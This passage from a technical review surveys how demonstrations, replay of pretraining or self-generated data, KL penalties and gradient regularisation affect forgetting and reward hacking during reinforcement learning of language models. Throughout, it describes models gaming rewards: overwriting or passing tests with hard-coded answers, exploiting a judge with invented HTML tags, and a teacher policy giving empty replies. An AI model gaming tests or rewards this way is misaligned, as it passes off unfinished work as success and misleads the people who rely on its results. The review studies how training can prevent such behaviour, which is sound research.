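| Fu and colleagues (SRFT) | DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 in mathematics, against 49.3 | Entropy; distance from the starting model |
| Dong and colleagues (RL-PLUS) | Another model | 53.4 in mathematics, against 45.5 | Entropy; problems solved in many attempts; programming scores before and after |
| Yao and colleagues (error-aware routing) | People | 82.3% of steps correct, against 81.5% | Forgetting of earlier groups of apps |

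None of these studies measured reward hacking, and only Yao and colleagues set out to measure forgetting. The entropy results do give some evidence about variety. Under reinforcement learning alone, Yan and colleagues' policy became almost deterministic after about 200 steps, while the policy trained with LUFFY remained more varied. But high entropy doesn't guarantee human-like outputs. When Dong and colleagues added outside data directly to the policy's own attempts, entropy rose sharply and the outputs became chaotic.

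Dong and colleagues also counted the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. With enough attempts, the starting model solved as many problems as the one trained by GRPO, and sometimes more, so GRPO had made some solutions harder to find. The model trained by RL-PLUS still solved more problems than the starting model.

### Whether demonstrations need to stay in play

The accuracy gains look less impressive once the SFT baselines are corrected. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that several papers had compared their hybrids with faulty SFT runs. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, made the optimiser discard most of the gradient in certain configurations. A second, smaller bug weighted examples of different lengths incorrectly. Fixing both raised the SFT model's average from 48.3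 to 54.0. The problem with SRFT's baseline was instead a learning rate that was too low.

With these problems fixed, ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on the six mathematics benchmarks, while SRFT, the best hybrid in the comparison, scored 53.2. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, SRFT still led by 62.5 to 59.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, which has less mathematical knowledge to begin with, the two-stage method led by 22 points.

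For accuracy in mathematics, training on the demonstrations first and then leaving them out seems to work at least as well as mixing them in throughout. Lowe and colleagues found the opposite in their harder communication game, where schedules that kept returning to human captions did much better. The two results are compatible because the reward in mathematics checks the answer, so later training can discard much of the demonstrator's style without lowering the score, whereas in the communication game only the captions carried information about English. Demonstrations are more likely to be needed throughout training when they contain something developers want that the reward leaves out, such as honest problem-solving under a flawed test.

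### Anchors that switch off when a hack succeeds

Most of the hybrids would protect poorly against hacking, because they reduce the demonstrations' influence when the policy earns high rewards. If all seven of the policy's attempts in a LUFFY group pass by overwriting the tests, they earn the same reward as the honest demonstration, so every advantage is zero and the demonstration has no effect on the update. The same happens in RL-PLUS, which also compares the rewards of the demonstrations and the attempts. Error-aware routing stops using the demonstration even earlier, since a single successful hack raises the best reward to the maximum and cancels the supervised step.

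These methods could still help before the policy discovers the hack, because teaching it to solve hard problems honestly reduces D, the advantage of hacking. This is plausible because when Wong and colleagues' model could solve more of the problems at the start, it hacked in fewer runs and began hacking later. SRFT is a better candidate for a lasting anchor, because its SFT loss doesn't depend on the reward and the weight on that loss approaches its maximum as the policy becomes more certain, as it would after settling on a hack.

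Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether a KL penalty that preserved the behaviour of a reference persona could prevent hacking during reinforcement learning. Without this anchor, their models hacked in 42 to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. With it, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy. The result shows that anchoring can work, but the anchor used no likelihood loss on human demonstrations, so whether such a loss would also work remains untested here.

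### When imitation itself causes forgetting

An anchor dataset may also cause some of the drift it is meant to prevent. The SFT loss pushes up the policy's score for each demonstrated token in proportion to one minus the token's probability. The push is 0.1 for a token the policy already gives 90%, and 0.99 for a token it gives 1%. Demonstrations unlike anything the policy would write therefore cause the largest changes, and because the policy uses the same weights for every input, these changes can damage other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting grows with distance from the starting policy is consistent with this.

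Fu and colleagues saw the effect when they applied SFT to a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Its mathematics average fell from 49.4 to 37.4, and a KL constraint recovered less than one point. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, SFT on mathematics made the model forget some of its programming ability. Its score on LeetCode problems fell from 22.8 to 8.3, and further training with GRPO didn't repair the damage. RL-PLUS, which also learned from outside demonstrations, raised the score to 27.8, so how a method uses demonstrations matters.

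The plain combined objective did badly in its main test on language models. Yan and colleagues added an ordinary SFT loss to reinforcement learning and scored 40.1 in mathematics, compared with 45.5 without it. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, they scored 46.0 with the SFT loss and 57.3 without it. The starting model scored 15.4 on those three, so the model still improved with the SFT loss, but by less. Dong and colleagues report the same score for this baseline on every mathematics benchmark, which suggests that the two papers share a single measurement.

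Yao and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They trained an agent on seven groups of apps in turn, without access to data from earlier groups, and measured how far its accuracy on each group had fallen by the end. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell by an average of 5.73 percentage points under SFT alone and 0.62 under GRPO. When they added an SFT loss on every example to GRPO, the drop was 0.57 points, so the demonstrations did not increase forgetting here. Using the supervised step only for failures reduced the drop to 0.33 points.

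The difference probably comes from how far the demonstrations were from what the policy already did. Yao and colleagues' agent had learned the format of the actions before reinforcement learning began, and a KL penalty also kept it near a reference model. Yan and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their base model had to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, also blame such mismatches. They reduce the weight of the demonstrations over time and give very improbable tokens less influence. This protects existing abilities, but it also weakens the anchor once an honest solution has become improbable.

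Yao and colleagues' full method also uses gradient surgery, which brought the average loss down to 0.02 points in combination with an adjustable weight. When the supervised gradient s and the reinforcement learning gradient r point in conflicting directions, meaning that s · r is negative, the trainer replaces s with

s − (s · r / ‖r‖²) r

This removes the part of s that opposes r. It works well when reinforcement learning is the part of training that preserves older abilities, as it was for these agents, but it would be harmful against a hack. In the example with a single hacking probability, the demonstrations push in exactly the opposite direction to the reward, so the surgery would remove their whole effect and the policy would hack every time. In a real network, some of the supervised gradient would survive, but a small update along the surviving part cannot lower the expected proxy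 reward. It therefore cannot make the policy give up a successful hack, because doing so always lowers that reward.

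## Replaying pretraining text and earlier training data

Replay means training a model again on data from an earlier stage of training while it learns something new. The supervised loss is the same as for demonstrations, but the replayed data may be unrelated to the new task. Developers use replay mainly to reduce forgetting, and nearly all the evidence for it concerns forgetting.

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

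The best-known case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations from about 40 contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of outputs, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. These models followed instructions much better than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard language tests. The researchers called this decline an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding the pretraining loss to reinforcement learning. They named the method PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and the pretraining mix.

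The policy π maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's response, and r is the reward model's score. The β term penalizes KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ is the weight on predicting that passage.

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The value of γ is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the scale of the reward and on how the trainer averages the log-likelihood. The trainer drew eight pretraining examples for every response the policy wrote, so a run of 256,000 responses used about two million examples. Drawing more examples makes the pretraining gradient less noisy even if γ stays the same. With four examples per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Using eight doubled the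 training time. Using thirty-two gave better human ratings in preliminary runs but took several times as long. The researchers also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
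|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, while the contractors' preference for the model's answers hardly changed. Replay recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 without replay and to 15.2 with it. The protection also weakened with longer training. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

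Replay also undid some improvements. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with a myth. Under a prompt with instructions to avoid myths and decline to answer if unsure, GPT-3 gave true answers 44% of the time, the model trained without replay 94%, and the model trained with replay 61%. Replay lowered the score less under the other two prompts. Pretraining text probably contains many of the myths, so training on it would make the model more likely to repeat them again.

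### What a larger KL penalty could not recover

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining loss, used GPT-3 as the KL reference, and raised the penalty coefficient β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. With the pretraining loss, any loss coefficient γ of 20 or more restored this model's performance on both benchmarks, and some values did so with little loss of reward.

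The likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts. Nearly half of these were requests for a piece of writing, and most of the rest were open questions, brainstorming or chat. A change in how the policy translates French would rarely affect the penalty, but it would affect the loss on French text.

This experiment tested for lost abilities, not reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues had added the KL penalty to guard against over-optimising the reward model, and one of their results suggests that replay cannot serve the same purpose. With pretraining text included, human ratings were best when the KL coefficient β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was zero. They did not establish why ratings were poor without the penalty, so this is only weak evidence.

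In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a 0.76-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, they took 0.2% to 5% of the training tokens from a fixed collection of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning traces, with the same composition as the data from the last stage before reinforcement learning. Without mixing, the loss on held-out text of this kind rose by 0.074 per token. Every mixture brought it below its starting value, with little reduction in mathematics accuracy.

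KL penalties of three strengths did less well than mixing. A stronger penalty limited the rise in loss, but the strongest one also cut accuracy in mathematics substantially. All five mixtures scored higher than all three penalties on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. In programming, however, the weaker KL penalties gave higher accuracy than mixing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, which at best preserves what a frozen model already knew. The mixed runs also trained on extra text, so part of their advantage is new learning rather than retention. For a developer who has such text, the practical conclusion is still the same as InstructGPT's.

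Replaying pretraining text can also reduce performance on the new task. In a smaller experiment, Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles and replayed worked solutions during reinforcement learning. They then added a little pretraining text in eight configurations. This lowered the loss on held-out pretraining text from 2.57–2.62 to 2.53–2.55, close to the 2.54 of a model not trained on the puzzles. But the model solved fewer puzzles in most comparisons, and its average score on general benchmarks rose by less than 0.7 points at best.

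### A two-mode model of replay

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain the effect of replay using a very simple case, in which a model can produce two kinds of output, old and new, that do not overlap. The model already produces each kind perfectly, so training can change only m, the share of its outputs that are old.

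Supervised training on new data alone minimises −ln(1 − m), apart from a constant, where m is the probability the model gives to old outputs. This loss is smallest at m = 0 because any probability given to old outputs is unavailable for new ones. The old behaviour therefore disappears, even though the new data doesn't contradict it and the model could still produce it perfectly.

Now let a fraction λ of the training data consist of old examples. The loss becomes

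−λ · ln m − (1 − λ) · ln(1 − m)

The loss has zero slope when m, the probability that the model produces old outputs, equals λ, the fraction of replayed data. With 10% replay, the model therefore ends up producing old outputs 10% of the time. Even a tiny amount of replay changes the outcome, because the first term of the loss grows without limit as m approaches zero.

The 10% is a share of outputs, not a test score. This model has no prompts, whereas a real language model can respond differently to a request for a translation and a request for a program, so a small share of replay can preserve most of an ability, as it did on SQuADv2.

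Reinforcement learning with a KL term behaves differently. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe it as minimising D(policy‖target), where the target gives the old behaviour a share α. The part that depends on m is

m · ln(m/α) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m)/(1 − α))

It is smallest at m = α, so the policy keeps the old behaviour without any replay, but only because the target already includes that behaviour. Reinforcement learning that maximises reward alone has no such target. With TTT-Discover, which the paper also analyses, the policy can abandon the lower-reward mode if the KL anchor is too weak.

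In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that the shape of the starting policy also affects which training method causes less forgetting. SFT can cause less than reinforcement learning when the policy has a single mode. Reinforcement learning preserved old behaviour better when the policy had several modes, a case they consider closer to a real language model.

For reinforcement learning with this kind of target, replay protects against batches that by chance contain few or no old examples, but it does not change the best value of m. If 1% of the policy's outputs are old, a batch of 64 contains none of them 53% of the time, and the update then reflects only the new behaviour. Replay puts old examples into nearly every batch, and the trainer gives them less weight so that the average gradient stays the same.

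The supervised calculation can also be applied to reward hacking, because Song and colleagues' algorithm trains the policy to imitate its own successful outputs. On some problems, only hacks may pass the tests, while the replayed data shows honest attempts that fail, such as an admission that the problem is too hard. If replay has a share λ of the training weight on such a problem, the policy settles at a hacking rate of 1 − λ, which is 95% for 5% replay. If honest attempts pass as often as hacks, both earn the same reward on average, and any amount of honest replay eventually removes the hack. A replay share large enough to prevent forgetting may therefore do very little to reduce hacking on the hardest problems.

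### Whether people must have written the replayed data

Replay normally requires the original training data, which many developers don't have. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model's own samples can replace it. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting the web text. Replaying real web text largely prevented this, and replaying text the model had generated worked as well.

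They compared two losses for the replayed text, the usual next-token loss and the KL divergence D(old model‖new model), which is calculated from both models' probabilities for every possible next token. On text sampled from the old model, both losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL loss is less noisy because it uses all the probabilities and not just the token that came next. The KL loss prevented forgetting slightly better.

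The choice of loss mattered much more when the text came from elsewhere. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language, and tested whether it still answered questions about science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they tried substituting either pretraining text for another model, OLMo 3, or text that Llama wrote when prompted with only the start-of-sequence marker. Texts written this way began with, for example, the title of a medical trial, a history of the Cinderella story or a Python script.

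Both substitutes almost eliminated forgetting with the KL loss, but the OLMo text made forgetting worse than no replay when used with the next-token loss. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss forced Llama to learn a new kind of text, whereas the KL loss only required its predictions to stay the same. For preventing forgetting, matching what the model already does seems to matter more than whether a person wrote the text.

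Replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, however strongly the researchers weighted the KL loss, but a model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, so they are only indirect evidence for self-generated replay during reinforcement learning.

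*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-generated replay on larger models that learned eight tasks in turn. After each task, the current model answers prompts from earlier tasks, a scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones join the training data for the next task. The method builds on the link Shenfeld and colleagues found between forgetting and KL divergence, since training on answers the model is already likely to produce changes it very little.

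Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the tasks without replay lowered its scores on earlier tasks by 13.93 points on average. Replaying the datasets' answers, in an amount equal to 1% of the new task's data, reduced the drop to 4.27 points. Replaying the same amount of the model's own best answers reduced it to 2.29 points, and increasing that amount to 10% reduced it to 0.65.

When the lowest-scoring answers were kept instead, the model forgot more than it did with the datasets' answers. These answers came from the same model, so on-policy sampling alone is not enough. Ranking answers by the model's own confidence worked about as well as using the scorer, with a drop of 2.08 points, and needed no correct answers. Both methods still need stored prompts from the earlier tasks.

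### What a model's own samples cannot supply

Self-generated samples provide no external standard for correcting the model. If the starting model gets a historical date wrong, its samples repeat the mistake, and replaying them preserves it. This is harmless when the goal is to keep the model as it was, but it limits how much such samples can help against reward hacking.

The effect of replaying a model's own samples depends heavily on when the model generated them. Wong and colleagues' coding model almost never hacked before reinforcement learning, so its samples from that time would contain almost no hacks, although most of the programs would be wrong. Replaying samples from after it had learned to overwrite the tests would reinforce the hack. On-policy replay takes its samples from the latest checkpoint, so any drift from one stage enters the training data for the next.

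Filtering the samples with the proxy reward would not solve this. On the hard problem discussed earlier, where hard-coded answers far outnumber real solutions, a filter that keeps every passing program would fill the replay data almost entirely with hacks. A confidence filter has no outside check either, and keeps the samples to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Someone therefore has to supply better judgement, for example through a reliable hidden test or work that people have checked. Human-written data can provide this if it covers the relevant behaviour. General pretraining text is a poor source, as InstructGPT's loss of truthfulness suggests, because it records what people write rather than what the designers want.

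### What current recipes disclose

InstructGPT's developers documented replay during reinforcement learning in unusual detail. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments. According to Maxim AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, an outside account of the training, the developers mixed in high-quality supervised data to keep the model from getting worse at tasks outside reinforcement learning. The account does not specify whether people wrote the data.

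Recent reports also describe replay in supervised training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) adapts Nemotron 3 Super, a fully open model with 120 billion parameters, for Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. The replayed data combined answers from the unmodified base model with some of its original post-training data, in a mixture Drayson chose through trials on a 4-billion-parameter model. *Enemray* (2026) describes a model for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, trained with replayed reasoning, coding, multilingual and instruction-following examples.

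| Work | Training that replay accompanies | Replayed data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining text | 8 examples per response, with a coefficient of 27.8 |
| Kimi K2, as Maxim AI describes it | Reinforcement learning | Supervised data | Unspecified |
| Song and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Web text, mathematics, code and reasoning traces | 0.2% to 5% of tokens |
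| Drayson (Jupiter-N) | Supervised fine-tuning | The base model's answers and its earlier training data | 22% of samples |
| *Enemray* | Supervised fine-tuning | General assistant examples | About 17% of the tokens in the loss |

These amounts are not directly comparable. Drayson's three replay datasets make up 22% of the samples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions are very long. The finished model did about as well as its base on grade-school mathematics (94.0% against 93.6%) and matched it on one test of instruction following. This comparison does not isolate the effect of replay, because Drayson also used a low learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights, either of which can limit forgetting on its own.

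## Penalising distance from a reference model

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model, so it anchors the policy without using a dataset during training.

### The objective and its optimum

For an input x, the policy π maximises

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ] − b · D(π‖ref)

where R is the reward and b is the penalty weight. The trainer estimates the divergence by scoring each sampled output under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities, so it needs no demonstrations.

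The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / b ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives this by showing that the objective is a KL divergence in disguise:

J(π) = b · ln Z(x) − b · D(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy π, and it is zero when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore obtained by multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(R/b) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

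Suppose the model cannot solve a coding problem, but the reference model overwrites the tests once in a thousand attempts. This hack earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. At b = 0.1, exp(1/b) is about 22,000, so the hack's weight before rescaling grows from 0.001 to about 22, while the total for all other outputs stays at 0.999. The optimal policy therefore hacks about 96% of the time. Keeping that rate below 10% requires b to be at least about 0.21.

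The table compares this with an output that earns the same reward but that the reference model often produces, such as an honest solution to an easier problem.

| Penalty weight b | Optimal rate of a rewarded output with reference probability 0.001 | Optimal rate of one with reference probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 99.5% |
| 0.22 | 9% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 88% |
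| 0.5 | 0.7% | 65% |

With a penalty weight between about 0.2 and 0.3, the model can learn to solve the easier problem almost every time and still rarely hack the impossible one. This is the best case for the penalty, because hacks are rare in the reference model and honest solutions are common.

The useful range of b is narrow, though, and depends on the size of the reward. Only the ratio R/b matters, so giving 3 points for a pass, as Wong and colleagues did, triples the weight needed. GRPO shifts the range again because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups and an exact KL gradient, b must be about 0.71 to keep the hack rate under 10%, and with any b below about 0.28 the policy ends up hacking every time.

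### How the penalty differs from a dataset

The penalty depends on how rare an output is under the reference model, not on whether it is honest. The table's column for the hack would also apply to an honest solution with a reference probability of 0.001, so a penalty weight that suppresses the hack would also stop the model from learning that solution.

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two outputs to the same input makes this explicit:

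π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) ] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / b )

*GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If the reference model assigns two images equal probability, their ratio under the policy depends only on the proxy reward, so any error in that reward directly affects the policy. If the rewards are equal instead, the ratio is the same as in the reference model. Hard-coded answers to the hard problem discussed earlier therefore stay twenty times as common as real solutions at every value of b.

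A human demonstration of the real solution could change that ratio, because it raises the probability of one passing program and not the other. However, a dataset affects inputs outside it only through generalisation, whereas the penalty applies to whatever the policy samples, including a trick that nobody foresaw when collecting the data.

The penalty also discourages the policy from unlearning faults it inherits from the reference model. Developers can choose a better reference, such as a model trained only on human driving, or use a discriminator trained to distinguish human outputs from the policy's.

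### The size and the direction of a change

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out what the penalty guarantees when the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. They assume exact gradient ascent from the reference model. The objective then never falls, so the penalty can never exceed the reward gained:

D(π‖ref) ≤ (p − p₀) / b

Here p₀ is the pass rate before training and p is the current one. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a limit on how far the hacking rate h can move from its starting value h₀:

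|h − h₀| ≤ √( D(π‖ref) / 2 )

The limit is very loose at ordinary weights. If a model initially passes 20% of the time, the divergence is at most 0.8/b. At a weight of b = 0.1, this is 8, so the inequality allows the hacking rate to change by up to 2, although a rate cannot change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would require a weight of 40, at which the policy could hardly learn anything.

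The penalty also does not determine the direction of the change. Suppose two kinds of program, A and B, both pass the tests, but one kind is correct and the other is a hack. Training makes the same updates whichever kind is the hack, because the tests, the rewards and the reference model are the same in both cases. An update that suppresses B and preserves A is therefore right only if B is the hack. Moya and colleagues prove that no method limited to this information can guarantee to reduce hacking without losing correct solutions. They extend the result to other penalties that use only the policy, the reference and the tests.

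This rules out a general guarantee, but the penalty can still work on a particular task. If the reference model learned mostly from honest programs, its probabilities carry some information about which programs are correct. The same argument explains why new human judgements can help where a stronger penalty cannot.

Moya and colleagues tested such judgements by auditing some of the passing outputs for correctness. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules. The test checked only the last two digits, and the prompt hinted at a wrong answer that would pass. After GRPO training, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. They then added a correction that lowers the probability of the hacks found in the audits, after removing the part that would change the pass rate. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when they audited every passing output and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.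 The starting model had learned from equal shares of correct answers and hacks, so it produced plenty of correct answers to reinforce. On a problem the model could not solve honestly, the correction would have no correct answers to make more likely.

A strong penalty can prevent training from reducing hacking. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. It has only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate its whole output distribution at every step. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

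When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the average share of wrong answers among accepted ones from about 13% to 2.5%. The checker rejected that answer on the other problems, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, each rejection also made the answer less likely where the checker accepted it. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting value, as the formula for the optimum implies, and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

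There was no such pressure against a wrong answer that the checker accepted on all 64 problems, and sampled GRPO amplified it strongly. Staying near the reference would help in that case. The penalty thus helps when the reference model's mix of honest and dishonest solutions is better than the one training would reach. Overwriting the tests works on every problem, so it is more like the wrong answer that the checker always accepts.

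### When the reference imitates people

Developers often want a policy to stay close to human behaviour, so they penalise its distance from a reference model that imitates people. Suppose people never overwrite the tests, but the reference model does so with probability 0.001 and otherwise matches them. The divergence that supervised training minimises, D(human‖ref), is then about 0.001, so the imitation is excellent by that measure. A policy identical to the reference model incurs no penalty, yet D(policy‖human) is infinite because the policy sometimes does something people never do.

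Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the human demonstrations and favours simple ones. For each explanation that fits the demonstrations, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts actions that maximise the reward. Demonstrations from before the event can't rule out this second explanation, so the imitator has to give it some probability.

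A policy can therefore wait for the event and then switch. The resulting KL divergence depends only on how many instructions it takes to describe the event and the switch, not on the length of the episode. More demonstrations help only by making simple new events harder to find, and this happens extremely slowly.

Real models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and the policy played a teacher that earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Another copy served as the policy's reference model. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it no longer restrained the policy once the policy found a good enough strategy, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it stopped it from learning at all. They then switched to a hard limit on total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats (units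 based on the natural logarithm) for a 256-token conversation.

At a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference model, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model scored its silence as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few empty replies accounted for most of the divergence. After those, the reference model gave further empty replies a high probability, so continuing them added almost no divergence. At 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies less reliably, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, still preferred the untrained model to this teacher 85% of the time.

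If the reference model gives a behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, a policy that always produces it has a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the reference model that imitates it. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. A low average per token therefore does not show that a policy is safe, and developers should monitor the total for the whole output.

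KL divergence is still a better choice than total variation distance. A limit of 0.1 on total variation would let the policy hack the reward 10% of the time even if the reference model never did, whereas the KL penalty is infinite if the policy can produce an output to which the reference model assigns zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns, and the leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a policy that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within the same limit of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but could miss an important possibility.

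### Rewards with extreme errors

Even a very tight KL limit may not protect against some reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the reference model's probability of producing outputs with large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

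If a policy produces outputs with rewards above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference, its average reward rises by about 10 points or more. If the reference produces such outputs with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore get the same gain in reward with almost no KL divergence by making its reward hacks rarer and more extreme. If the reference probability is e^(−t), a light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 for both values of t.

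When the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, but their true value is no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will always find these policies.

The errors in current reward models seem less extreme. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would score unusually well on the larger model, Starling 7B. Using the best one 1% of the time would move the policy about 13 nats from the reference model and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Pass-or-fail tests avoid the problem because their reward has an upper limit, although the earlier example shows that a bounded reward still allows plenty of hacking.

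Their theory also contains a strong result in favour of the penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit. Optimisation then finds good outputs as well as overrated ones.

It is hard to make a reward model's errors independent of the quality of the output. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre outputs, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In a coding environment, a program that overwrites the tests is scored a full point too high because it doesn't solve the problem.

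### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the distance penalty with a penalty on the steepness of the reward. The policy maximises

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ] − c · ‖∇E[ R(x, y) ]‖²

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights and c sets the strength. They reason that similar outputs should usually have similar true value. If a small change in the policy causes a large change in reward, the reward model is probably wrong there, so training should prefer flat regions. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which describes text very well, so the case for language models rests on the experiments.

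The method adds little to training time. The trainer calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same outputs. In one setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The reward came from either fixed rules or a small language model judge with access to the correct answer.

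| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the judge scored answers, policies trained without a KL penalty learned to add brackets and invented HTML tags that earned high scores for wrong answers. The penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing and produced a useful model. When rules scored the answers, the penalty gave the larger policy no benefit and made the smaller one about eight points worse, since rules are harder to exploit.

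Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases, but it can fail when a hack is flat. Overwriting the tests may be such a hack, because the program passes whatever else it contains. In an extreme example from Moya and colleagues, the tests accept everything, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the penalty has no effect on how many answers are wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. At the optimum, each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/b) again, so two rounds have the same effect as one round with half the KL weight. A hack held to 10% in the first round would reach about 92% in the second.

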